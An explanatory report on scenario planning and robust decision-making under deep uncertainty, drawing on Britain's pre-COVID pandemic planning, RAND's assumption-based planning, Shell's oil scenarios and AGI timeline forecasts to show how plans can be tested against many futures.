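# Scenario planning and robust decision-making when future technology cannot be predicted

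## Why some futures cannot be listed or given probabilities

Scenario planning and robust decision-making are methods for choosing a course of action when nobody can confidently predict the future. Scenario planners describe several different futures and ask how a plan would fare in each. Robust decision-making extends this to hundreds or thousands of futures, usually using computers, to find plans that perform acceptably across a wide range of them. Both methods developed mainly in defence, energy, water and climate planning, and researchers have recently begun to apply them to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They suit what specialists call deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely different outcomes are, what causes what, or all the things that could happen.

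Hallett (2024), who chaired Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19, traced the country's pandemic planning before 2020 in *Module 1 report*. From 2005 until just before the pandemic, influenza ranked highest in the government's assessments of civil emergencies, and from 2008 officials published a version of these as the National Risk Register. In 2018 a senior official told the incoming health secretary that the chance of a flu pandemic in any given year was 3%, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and that a "reasonable worst case" would kill 750,000 people. By 2019 the worst case had grown to 820,000 deaths, assuming that half the population (32.8 million people) fell ill and 2.5% of them died.

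The assessments included one other scenario for human disease, an outbreak of a new infection other than flu. Officials modelled it on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003, and in 2019 they estimated that such an outbreak would kill 200 people in Britain. COVID-19 killed more than 225,000 people there. Neither plan covered a relative of SARS that caused a pandemic on the scale of flu.

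Accounts of this failure often single out asymptomatic spread, in which people who feel well pass on a virus. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says that the British preparations did not anticipate it. This is true of the SARS-like scenario. Silent infection was not widespread in SARS, and officials assumed that basic contact tracing would control such an outbreak. The COVID-19 virus differed on this point, according to *Chapter 1*, a UK government review of what scientists learned about it. As late as 26 February 2020, the SAGE secretariat, which served the government's emergency science advisers, said only that it could not rule out asymptomatic transmission (*Current understanding of COVID-19 compared with NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions*, 2020).

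The criticism needs rewording for influenza, because silent infection was widespread in all five flu pandemics that Hallett lists from 1918 onwards. The flu planners' mistake was instead to assume that the virus would sweep through the population whatever the government did, so they planned to cope with the sick and the dead. Nobody had prepared border screening, quarantine and contact tracing on the scale needed for a silently spreading pandemic.

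Part of the trouble was that people confused scenarios with forecasts. A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how probable it is, so events can count against it. Thirty pandemics in a century, for example, would discredit a forecast of a 3% chance of a pandemic each year. A scenario is a description of a possible future, or a group of similar ones, that planners can test a plan against. It includes no claim about what will happen or how probable it is, and it can be useful for testing plans even if it never comes true. The British assessors wrote that readers should take their worst cases as "a scenario, not a prediction". Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu, had worried that people would read them as predictions anyway, and Hallett concluded that planners did come to treat the outcome in the flu scenario as inevitable.

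A factor is anything that shapes the future and could turn out in more than one way, such as a virus's route of transmission or its death rate. A future, in the strict sense, is one complete combination of values, one for every factor. A strategy is a course of action the planner could choose, including any rules for changing it later, such as closing the borders once cases reach a certain number. The figure of 820,000 deaths depends on a strategy as well as a virus, because the assessors left out the effect of any countermeasures and so described a flu pandemic that the government does nothing to slow.

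### Three separate difficulties

A planner may know what could happen but not how likely it is. Counting past events sometimes provides an estimate. A 2019 risk assessment released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) gives the chance of a flu pandemic as 3–4% a year, based on four pandemics in a hundred years and three in the 20th century. But four events are too few for a precise estimate. If pandemics strike at random, a true rate of anywhere from about one to about ten a century could plausibly have produced four, so the yearly chance could be as low as about 1% or as high as about 10%. For diseases other than flu there was even less evidence. In 2013 the government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens judged an outbreak like SARS likely, but said it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that.

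A missing probability matters for some decisions but not others. Suppose a health ministry can afford either a stockpile of flu drugs or a national testing service.

| Deaths averted | Next pandemic is flu | Next pandemic is another virus |
|---|---|---|
| Drug stockpile | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Testing service | 40,000 | 80,000 |

Let *p* be the probability that the next pandemic is flu. The expected number of deaths averted is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability, which gives 10,000 + 90,000*p* for the stockpile and 80,000 − 40,000*p* for the testing service. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.54. An adviser who believes *p* is 0.8 will recommend the stockpile (82,000 against 48,000), and one who believes it is 0.4 will recommend testing (64,000 against 46,000). Their disagreement matters because their estimates fall on either side of 0.54. If every credible estimate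 were above 0.6, advisers could disagree about *p* and still all recommend the stockpile.

There can also be too many combinations of factors to examine. Ten factors with five possible values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, futures. A team that spent one minute on each without stopping would need eighteen and a half years, and an eleventh factor would raise that to almost ninety-three. Three scenarios, each describing a single future, would cover about one in three million of the original set. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) distinguishes this combinatorial explosion from deep uncertainty. The distinction is sound, since a chess player faces no unknown probabilities but still cannot examine every line of play.

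The two difficulties make each other worse. If the ten factors are independent, forty numbers are enough to give every future a probability, four for each factor, because the fifth probability follows from the other four. If the factors can influence one another in any way, the forecaster has to supply 9,765,624. Computers help a good deal with the number of futures. At a thousandth of a second per future, a machine would get through the whole set in under three hours, provided somebody has a model that can work out what happens in each. Britain's planners did not come close to that. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that compiled the risk assessments, told the inquiry that her team did not realistically have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios.

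A computer search cannot consider a possibility that was left off the list. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, give the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when some people thought importing coal was a workable alternative. Scientists had discovered in the nineteenth century that human activity could warm the climate through the greenhouse effect, but the danger became fairly widely known only in the 1970s and played no part in the Icelandic decision. The planners chose well, but without considering one of the best reasons for their choice. Hydropower now supplies about 55% of the country's energy and coal about 2%, compared with 6% and 25% worldwide. The planners presumably didn't consider large-scale wind and solar power either, so their list of options was incomplete, as was their list of outcomes.

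Philosophers and economists call this unawareness, and some have modeled it formally. Being unaware of an outcome is different from thinking it improbable. When an analyst divides 100% among the outcomes on a list, any outcome left off the list gets zero, even though nobody considered how likely it was.

Steele and Stefánsson's account of unawareness also includes familiar possibilities that a decision-maker simply fails to bring to mind. The British government's omission of a coronavirus pandemic from its list was closer to this kind, since many outsiders could have named the possibility. Researchers had described coronaviruses as a "clear and present danger". Several departments told the inquiry that COVID-19 had been a "black swan", an event outside reasonable contemplation, but Hallett rejected this because SARS and a later coronavirus, MERS, had made a pandemic from the same family of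 viruses foreseeable.

### Levels of uncertainty

Decision theorists have long sorted choices by how much the chooser knows. The best-known scheme, published by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957, has three categories. Under certainty, each action leads to a single known outcome. Under risk, an action may lead to any of several outcomes whose probabilities are known, as in roulette. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are completely unknown or have no meaning. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical study of decision methods for deep uncertainty, compares this scheme with a scale with more levels that Warren Walker and colleagues proposed in 2003. This report adds the examples in the last column.

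| Walker and colleagues | What the planner knows | Luce and Raiffa | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The outcome of each action | Certainty | The price in a signed contract |
| Statistical uncertainty | The outcomes and their probabilities | Risk | Roulette |
| Scenario uncertainty | A range of outcomes, but too little about their causes to give probabilities | Uncertainty | A SARS-like outbreak, as British experts saw it in 2013 |
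| Recognised ignorance | That knowledge of causes and probabilities is lacking, and that even scenarios have a weak basis | No separate class | "Disease X", a label for a pathogen nobody has yet identified |
| Total uncertainty | Not even that something is unknown | No separate class | Greenhouse warming, for Iceland's planners in 1904 |

Deep uncertainty starts at about the third row. Mogensen and Thorstad quote an encyclopedia of operations research that applies the term when people can list several plausible alternatives but not rank them by likelihood, and also when they know only that they do not know. They suggest adding a level between statistical and scenario uncertainty for cases where the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no single figure, such as a yearly chance of a flu pandemic between 1% and 10%. They think unawareness belongs near the bottom of the scale, though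 it could also be treated as uncertainty about what the list of possibilities contains.

One problem can fall in several rows at once. Walker and colleagues also ask where in the analysis the uncertainty lies: in the choice of which parts of the world to include, the equations, the constants or the data. For example, a hydrologist may understand very well how rain becomes river flow but have little idea how much rain will fall in 2070.

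### Predicting first or testing plans first

Official planning commonly follows what critics call "predict, then act". Analysts list risks and rank them by estimated likelihood and impact, and the government prepares for those at the top. Any error in the prediction carries over into the ranking and the preparations. Robert Lempert, a RAND researcher who helped to develop the alternative to this approach, argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that under deep uncertainty, prediction-based methods can often undermine trust as well as hinder good decisions.

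Pandemic planners also lack some information because it does not exist yet, so more research beforehand would not supply it. A British assessment from 2014, also among the papers of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), warned that nobody can determine many of the features that decide how severe a virus will be until it has infected a significant number of people.

The alternative is to start with the plan and test it against many futures. A planner might combine four routes of transmission, four death rates between 0.01% and 10%, silent spread or none, and an effective drug at the outset or none, which gives 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 futures. For each one, the planner asks whether the existing strategy would keep deaths below a level that ministers have set. The results show where the strategy fails and needs repair. Robust Decision Making, a RAND method, does this by computer with far larger sets of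 futures. Hallett similarly advises the government to vary the characteristics of the pathogen, work out the range of impacts, and set out the possible responses and their side effects before an outbreak.

Hammond raised the objection of cost when she told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything, and Hallett accepted that preparedness has proper limits. Costs stay down because many futures call for the same things, such as a testing service that can grow quickly, so 64 futures do not require 64 plans. Likelihood still matters, because someone has to judge whether the futures in which a plan fails are plausible enough to justify spending money on them. But that is often easier than estimating an exact probability. In the example of the stockpile and the testing service, the ministry only needs to judge whether *p* is above or below 0.54.

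Mengesha and colleagues think AI is particularly ill-suited to ranking by likelihood. Experts' estimates of when AI will reach given levels of ability differ by orders of magnitude, new abilities can emerge abruptly, and systems fail in ways that are hard to predict. They add that Britain's classified risk assessment leaves out emerging risks whose assessed likelihood is below one in 100,000 years. A threat whose likelihood nobody can estimate is hard to include under that rule, however serious it might be.

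Ordinary forecasting remains the better tool for many decisions. Suppose gritting a town's roads costs £10,000 a night and ice on untreated roads causes £100,000 of damage. Gritting saves money on average whenever the chance of ice is above 10%. Over a hundred nights on which forecasters put the chance at 20%, gritting every time costs £1 million and never gritting costs about £2 million. Expected value works here because the forecasters have long records of similar nights and learn by morning whether they were right, because everyone agrees on what can happen, and because the town can survive a run of bad luck. Testing the plan against thousands of imagined winters would add little.

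Risk registers mix risks that cannot be given probabilities with others that can. Suzanne Raine, a former head of Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, complained in *National Risk Register* (2021), written for the defence think tank RUSI, that officials had come to assume that ranking threats by statistical likelihood was a step towards managing them. But Raine noted that forecasting was rightly central to the register's treatment of floods and storms, for which the Met Office has established procedures.

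British officials now use both approaches. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still places risks on a grid of likelihood and impact, and it gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a 5–25% chance over five years. (The old flu estimate of 3% a year compounds to about 14% over five years, which is within that range.) The guide also says that officials cannot perfectly predict how risks will unfold, so they prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. The Cabinet Office's pandemic entry keeps a flu-like illness as its worst case, with up to 840,000 deaths, and adds variations with other pathogens, some of which spread by other routes.

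## Setting up the decision before imagining futures

A factor belongs in the analysis only if learning its value could change the choice. Suppose the health ministry can afford either the stockpile of flu drugs or the testing service, and a severe winter would add 20,000 deaths whichever it bought. The ministry can ignore the winter in this decision, although it is uncertain and deadly, because it doesn't change the difference between the two options. Drug resistance matters because it could change which option is better. If the flu strain resisted the drugs, so that the stockpile averted 30,000 deaths instead of 100,000, testing would avert more, at 40,000. Testing would then be the better purchase against flu as well as other viruses, so the ministry could choose it without deciding which kind of pandemic was more likely.

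Which factors are relevant therefore depends on the options. If the ministry could also buy extra hospital beds for the winter, the weather would matter after all. This is why RDM analysts set out the decision before they build any futures.

Popper (2022) writes in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* that analysts who start from prediction tend to focus on which assumptions about the future are most reliable, so they address planners' questions only indirectly. Their work also grows as they add detail in the hope of a more accurate forecast. A team modeling Ukraine's farm output, for example, is tempted to separate wheat, rye and buckwheat, and then to divide the country into climate zones. The extra detail would help someone decide how much buckwheat to buy, but probably not where to station troops.

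Some beliefs about AI change people's choices. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive government response, so whether that advantage exists is a factor worth including in that decision.

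### The framing table

RDM analysts sort the parts of a decision into four categories, abbreviated XLRM. The fullest early example is RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes published in 2003. They asked what near-term strategy would help ensure both strong economic growth and a healthy environment over the twenty-first century.

| Letter | What goes there | In the sustainability study |
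|---|---|---|
| X: outside uncertainties | Factors the planner does not control | Economic growth, population, how much pollution the environment can absorb, what future governments will know and value |
| L: levers | Actions the planner could take, which combine into strategies | A pollution tax; later, near-term targets for emissions |
| R: relations | How actions and outside factors together produce results | The equations of a simple computer model called Wonderland |
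| M: measures | Standards for judging the results | Income per person, length of life and the state of the environment, weighted in four ways |

The team filled in the first row by identifying the assumptions behind opposing policy arguments. Much of the dispute between those who saw limits to growth and those who did not was about two rates: how fast the economy grows, and how fast innovation reduces the pollution from each unit of output. Suppose output grows by 3% a year. If pollution per unit falls by 2% a year, total pollution after a century is about two and a half times today's level. If it falls by 4% a year, total pollution drops to about a third of what it is today. A small disagreement about one rate can therefore lead people to opposite views on whether to act.

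The team also put the choices of future governments under X, because today's planners can influence those choices but cannot make them. The team therefore varied how well later governments would detect environmental damage and how much they would care about it.

For the relations, the team used their own version of Wonderland because several more detailed and more widely used models could not produce a wide enough range of futures. It had 43 adjustable inputs, which they restricted to values that reproduced past trends and a range of existing forecasts. They argue that extra detail can help rule out implausible futures or compare more policies, but that no amount of it will make the century predictable.

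### Finding the assumptions a plan depends on

An analyst can fill in an XLRM table before anyone has a plan. In assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, analysts start with an existing plan and look for ways it could fail.

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out five steps. Planners identify the plan's important assumptions, then ask which of them a plausible event could overturn within the planning period. For each vulnerable assumption, they choose signposts to watch, shaping actions to influence whether it holds, and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), illustrates the two kinds of action with a dinner date and an unreliable car. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and arranging beforehand to borrow a neighbour's is a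 hedging action.

An assumption counts as important only if planners would have to change the plan significantly if it were false. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces. It had spent a great deal preparing for this, but its plans would have stayed the same if it had fought alone, so the assumption was not important by this definition. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the plans would have been in serious trouble if it were false. Dewar later called such important assumptions "load-bearing".

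The RAND team found 23 assumptions in the Army's draft doctrine, 15 explicit and eight implicit. To find out what might overturn them, the team asked 16 RAND analysts and Army officers to imagine waking after thirty years asleep. They had to say what the Army's job should now be, but first they could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. This helped identify relevant factors, since participants had no reason to use a question on something that wouldn't change their answer. One participant asked whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield. The team matched the questions to the assumptions and developed four of the pairs into full scenarios. One pair contrasted the assumption that the Army would play a primary role in keeping the world stable with the possibility that the United Nations had taken over that job.

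Britain's assumption that basic contact tracing would work against a SARS-like outbreak was of this sort. Planners could have exposed the weakness by asking what would happen if tracing failed, without estimating the chance of a coronavirus pandemic.

When there are too many assumptions to study, however, Dewar and colleagues suggest dropping those with the lowest risk, defined roughly as importance multiplied by the probability of failure. This requires the likelihood estimates that planners were trying to avoid. The team advises against dropping any assumption if possible, and points out that the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe once looked unlikely enough to leave out.

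Dewar admits that measuring how many surprises the method has prevented is hard, and offers cases instead. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to be assuming the economic boom would continue. The planner was surprised, but agreed that it would be prudent to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished considering one. The case is decent evidence that outsiders can find an assumption insiders have missed, but not that the company did better as a result.

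### Preparing for AGI without an agreed date

Most plans for advanced AI assume a date when it will arrive. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the forecasts and asked which policies depend on them. The forecasts use different definitions and were made in different years.

| Who made the forecast | When | Median date |
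|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, for machines that outperform people at every task | 2022 | 2060 |
| AI researchers, same question a year later | 2023 | 2047 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027* | Late 2025 | About 2030 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, under a less demanding definition | Early 2026 | About 2033 |

Kokotajlo's estimate had been about 2027 earlier in 2025, so it had moved later, but it soon moved earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for a related milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project shortened its timelines slightly again in its next update.

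A policy built around any one of these dates would have needed constant revision. Sarma and colleagues at RAND therefore separate policies that make sense only under particular timelines from those worth having under all of them. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs before helping workers makes sense only if it is not. Governments should keep such policies under review and agree in advance on what evidence would prompt a reassessment. The policies worth having under any timeline include building technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track their progress, and forums for international coordination. They would also support research and training continuously, since stopping and starting with each new forecast is expensive.

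The second group depends on timelines more than it appears to. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if some AI company leaders are right to expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, many of these preparations may not be ready in time. Suppose a government starts a testing institute in 2026 that takes six years to become useful. If the forecast for human-level AI moves from 2047 to 2040, the institute would still be ready in time. If it moves from 2033 to 2030, the institute would be too late, which might justify paying more for a smaller one that opens sooner. The RAND team also largely assumes that AI will keep improving, so it has not tested its robust policies against a long stagnation.

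People who want to plan for early AGI often argue that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. If AGI arrived in the early 2030s and governments were not ready, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrived in 2050, a government that had prepared in the 2020s would still have its experts and testing laboratories. But Sarma and colleagues point out that money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. Premature regulation can also favour large companies over small ones, hamper the use of AI for defence, and discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was abandoned.

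Whether it is worth preparing for early AGI depends heavily on the preparation. Suppose being caught unprepared would cause £200 million of harm, and that either a testing laboratory or a licensing scheme would prevent it. A laboratory that costs £10 million and has no other benefits is worth building if the chance of early AGI is above 5%, but for a licensing scheme that costs the economy £150 million, the chance has to be above 75%. If the harm were £200 billion instead, both thresholds would fall below 0.1%, and almost any preparation would look worthwhile. Sarma and colleagues likewise object that the argument for preparing, taken to extremes, can justify nearly any level of precaution.

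They recommend looking first for actions that are useful in many futures. For security and safety, though, they accept the asymmetry and say that governments should plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building the capacity to evaluate AI before it is needed does much less harm than facing a dangerous system without it. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it is a reasonable one for testing laboratories. It does not apply to every restriction proposed in the name of safety.

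### An office with three strategies

In a hypothetical example, a government office has £100 million to spend over five years on preparing for advanced AI. Its director is considering three strategies.

- **A, plan for steady progress:** £80 million to retrain workers and help public services adopt AI, and £20 million for safety testing and emergency preparations.
- **B, heavy precaution:** £20 million for retraining and adoption, and £80 million for testing and emergencies.
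- **C, a mixture with a reserve:** £40 million for each, and £20 million held back until the office knows more.

| Letter | The office's entries |
|---|---|
| X | Speed of AI progress; whether dangerous abilities appear before defences against them; how well companies' own safeguards work; whether other governments cooperate |
| L | A, B and C, including C's rule for releasing the reserve |
| R | How long a testing team takes to build; how many dangerous systems it would catch; how retraining affects employment; how fast the office could spend the reserve |
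| M | Harm from AI accidents and misuse; incomes of workers who lose their jobs; benefits of AI that people lose or receive late |

The table says nothing yet about how well each strategy performs. Even so, it is easy to get wrong.

Suppose a colleague adds "whether the country is ready for an AI emergency" to the first row. Readiness depends partly on what the office decides. In a future where the country is already ready, A would look safe because of preparations that would be made only under B. Britain's figure of 820,000 flu deaths similarly mixed the effects of the government's strategy with those of the virus. Planners can avoid this mistake by asking who controls each factor. A law that requires companies to obtain a licence is an outside uncertainty for this office but a lever for parliament. Offering to share test results with another country is a lever, but that country's reply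 is an uncertainty. A government powerful enough to slow AI progress would need to separate its own influence on the speed of progress from the influences it doesn't control, which is one reason Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how timelines would change under different policies.

The second row has gaps too. A, B and C all divide the same money between the same two programmes. None of them pays a foreign institute to do the testing, for example, or trains existing regulators instead of hiring a new team. The RAND sustainability team began with a single lever, the pollution tax, and gave its short list of options as the main reason not to base actual policy on the study. The list was short partly because the team's model, Wonderland, included neither education nor scientific research, so the team could not test spending on either. Dewar recommends showing outsiders a list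 of assumptions with a note that these are all the planners could think of, because a newcomer will often add something obvious. This should also work for a list of options.

Finally, whoever chooses the measures can settle the result before the analysis starts. The office would give B a large advantage by counting only accidents and misuse, or A by counting only the benefits of AI. The RAND team scored each future on four measures. Two used income and length of life, one for rich countries and one for the whole world, and the other two added the environment to each. In some of the team's futures, later generations protect themselves from environmental decline but let nature perish. People who care mainly about income might accept that outcome, but environmentalists would be appalled. The team did not claim that its measures represented real people's values, and nine RAND experts had stood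 in for the public.

The office should therefore report its three measures separately, and ask displaced workers, AI companies and safety researchers what is missing. Some results will still be easier to count than others. The office can record the date and victims of a harmful accident, but nobody can count the inventions that a rule discouraged or the accidents that a testing team prevented.

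## Planning with two futures or two axes

The director of the AI office faces four outside uncertainties and has too little time to study every combination. The quickest way to start is with a binary framing, which describes the future as one of two contrasting cases, such as fast and slow AI progress. The director then asks how strategies A, B and C would do in each case. This gives only six results to work out, few enough for a minister to remember.

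A four-box grid adds a second factor. To build one, planners take these steps:

1. List the factors that could change the choice, and pick the two that matter most and are hardest to predict.
2. Give each factor two clearly different values.
3. Cross them to get four boxes, and work out how the world might arrive in each.
4. Ask how every strategy would perform in every box.

The director might cross the speed of AI progress with how well companies' own safeguards work. The two should be considered together because one can change the effect of the other. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, gives an example. Someone might prefer AGI in about 20 years to AGI in about five, and might prefer that AI be easy to make safe. But if it is easy to make safe, the same person might want AGI sooner. Studying each factor separately would miss this. A grid can also have more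 than two values on each side. For example, three dates and three levels of difficulty give nine boxes.

### Shell before the oil crisis

The best-known scenario exercise took place at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, and one of its first steps was a four-box grid that didn't help. Wack (1985), who led Shell's scenario team in the 1970s, describes it in *Scenarios*. Around 1970 he worked for Shell's French subsidiary, which faced two obvious uncertainties. Natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, might be plentiful or scarce. France might keep rules that favoured its national oil companies, or it might have to liberalise them to comply with European policy.

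Working out all four scenarios in the detail of a normal plan would have almost quadrupled the work. The grid also led only to obvious, simplistic strategies that conflicted with one another. For example, Shell should presumably expand if gas was scarce and the market open, and hold back if gas was plentiful and the market closed.

Shell's central planners had similar trouble in 1971 with four scenarios about oil taxes, economic growth and rival fuels, which managers did not know how to use. The managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration, so Wack did not attribute their difficulty to a fear of uncertainty. Geological theories and similar rock formations guided them when they chose where to drill, but the scenarios gave them a range of numbers with no basis for judging between them.

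The team therefore studied what the oil-producing countries would want. It sorted them by the size of their reserves and by how much oil revenue they could usefully spend, and concluded that no country had both large reserves and a large capacity to spend. Saudi Arabia, for example, had vast reserves but would soon earn more than its government could spend sensibly, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. This was also a grid, but of countries instead of futures, and it gave managers a reason to expect a shortage.

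In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil became scarce and expensive around 1975, when an agreement on producers' taxes was due for renegotiation. The B family assumed there would be enough oil, and the team included it mainly to show managers what their existing plans took for granted. One B scenario, nicknamed "three miracles", could happen only if companies found enough oil in every region at once, producing countries pumped it as fast as customers wanted, and no war or accident interrupted supply. There would be no spare capacity to make up for an interruption. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at about 30% for each region. If five regions had to succeed and their results were independent, the chance of success in all five was 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

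Comparing two futures in this way can show people that they are relying on an assumption they hadn't noticed. The comparison got the attention of Shell's top managers, but Wack found that no more than a third of the company's important decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He later thought that six scenarios had been far too many.

In 1973 the team dropped the B family and told managers that a disruption was certain, although nobody knew its date or size. This was closer to a forecast than a scenario. The team kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared for it. A new oil facility typically took five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off. The Arab oil embargo began in October 1973.

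### How much the scenarios helped

The business magazine strategy+business credits Shell's scenarios with alerting its directors to the 1973 oil crisis and several later shocks, including the price rise of 1979 and the collapse of 1986. Jefferson (2022), who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, disputes much of this in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. Shell's January 1973 planning book, which included the three A scenarios, had oil rising to no more than $6.15 a barrel even in the scenario called "Energy Crisis". Jefferson had privately guessed $10 to $12, which was about right. The team correctly identified who would cause the shock, but the highest price in its scenarios was little more than half the real one, and it expected the shock about two years too late.

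Jefferson also blames the scenarios for an expensive mistake. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power took market share from oil, and this led Shell to buy half of a reactor company, Gulf General Atomics, in 1973. Shell sold its share back in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. As for 1979, Jefferson says that Wack and a senior colleague, Ted Newland, paid too little attention to the risk of upheaval in the Middle East, although a scenario book from June 1978 did mention a possible coup in Iran. Jefferson, who argued at the time that the Shah would fall, is not a neutral witness, but the prices come from dated documents, which are better evidence than memory. Jefferson also describes successes, such as using a scenario called "Hard Times" in 1981 to talk colleagues out of expanding Shell's refineries.

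Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario work. They write in *Living in the Futures* that they have no solid examples of Shell anticipating events better than other companies. They think the global scenarios helped only indirectly, for instance by letting managers question official assumptions without taking sides.

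Drawing on Shell's scenario archive, the historian Jenny Andersson argues in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) that the company also wanted to influence outsiders. Shell shared its first scenarios with British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. A company trying to persuade governments has a reason to choose scenarios that support its message, so it is harder to judge Shell's scenarios as an attempt to understand the future.

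### Why two cases are attractive

According to Wilkinson and Kupers, Shell's planners produced six or seven scenarios at a time in the early years and usually three by the mid-1970s, but managers tended to treat the middle one as the best guess. From 1989 they normally wrote two, because people could remember and use them more easily. Four-box grids were never central to Shell's method, but became associated with it because Peter Schwartz, who ran the scenario team in the early 1980s, later promoted them as a consultant.

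Managers who see one optimistic and one pessimistic scenario will also plan for something in between, according to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a summary of Wack's advice. Suppose a rival product will either take a company's whole market or fail completely. A factory half the normal size would be too big in the first case and too small in the second. Wack recommended describing different worlds instead of better and worse results in the same world. Shell's 1989 pair did this fairly well. In one scenario, countries protected their own industries and traded through bilateral deals. In the other, environmental concerns dominated politics and limited the growth of the energy business.

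The technology publisher O'Reilly applied the two-case method to AI in an essay about 2026 and beyond. In the first case, AI is an "economic singularity". AI systems become able to do most of the thinking that people do at work, and the economy changes within the decade. Owners of capital gain at the expense of workers, and the first companies and countries to master the technology extend their lead. In the second case, AI is a "normal technology", an idea from the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. AI is still important, but it takes decades to spread because of security problems, regulation, training and the cost of fitting it into existing work.

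O'Reilly argued that OpenAI was betting on the first case by building far more computing capacity than it could pay for. A company that could sell AI services for more than they cost to provide would do well in either case. A small business can ask whether its product would still make money if investors stopped subsidising the AI model behind it.

O'Reilly's first case combines at least four factors: how capable AI becomes, how quickly people adopt it, who gets the income, and whether early leaders stay ahead. If each of these four could go either way, there would be 16 combinations, and a pair of cases describes two of them. The second case could mean that somebody builds true AGI and businesses adopt it slowly, or that AI stops improving. A young accountant would want to know which to expect, because slow adoption would give a long warning before a large change, while an end to AI progress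 may mean no large change at all.

The two cases also conflict less than they appear to. O'Reilly describes AI investment as a bubble if the second case is right, but points out that the railways, the electricity grid and fibre-optic networks all attracted excessive speculation and still supported decades of growth. A crash in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence about AI's eventual impact. O'Reilly thinks an outcome between the two cases is most likely. For example, AI might reach human level in coding, text and video but remain a normal technology for physical tasks and complex reasoning.

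### An option that looks pointless

Planners who leave out a middle case can end up rejecting the best option. Suppose a labour ministry considers two futures, one in which AI rapidly transforms work throughout the economy and one in which change is slow everywhere. It can afford one of three programmes. P gives income support to most of the workforce, Q offers general retraining to anyone who wants it, and R sends specialist teams to help workers in one industry at a time. The ministry scores each programme out of 100 on how well it would protect livelihoods relative to its cost.

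| Programme | Rapid change everywhere | Slow change everywhere | Omitted case: rapid change in a few industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: income support | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| Q: general retraining | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| R: specialist teams | 50 | 50 | 80 |

In the first two columns, with *p* now the probability of rapid change everywhere, the expected score is 10 + 80*p* for P, 50 + 10*p* for Q and 50 for R. P is better than Q when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. R looks pointless because Q scores higher in one case and the same in the other. Officials would probably drop R and argue only about whether *p* is above 57%.

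In the omitted case R is the best of the three by a wide margin. The specialist teams can cope with a few badly affected industries, but they could not reach the whole economy and would have little to do if change were slow everywhere. R's average score across the two extremes is 50, which does not show that it would score 80 in between. If the two extremes are equally likely, the chance of the omitted case only has to be above one in nine for R to have the highest expected score of the three.

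Each case represents a group of futures, but the planner usually examines only one future from each group. Two cases are therefore enough only if the ranking of the options stays the same throughout each group. The ministry's two cases do not meet this condition. If rapid change in a few industries is grouped with rapid change everywhere, the ranking within that group reverses from P, Q, R to R, Q, P. If it is grouped with slow change, R goes from tying with Q to scoring twice as high.

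The size of the gaps can matter even when the ranking holds. Suppose P's lead over Q in a more typical future of rapid change is 10 points rather than 30. P is still ahead there, but *p* now has to be above 80%, instead of 57%, for P to be the better choice overall.

Planners cannot check every future in a group, but they can catch some of the worst mistakes with a quick test. For each option that the two cases rule out, they can try to describe a plausible future in which it would be the best one. Ten minutes on R might have been enough to think of an economy in which AI transforms call centres and accountancy but hardly affects building sites.

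### The two endings of *AI 2027*

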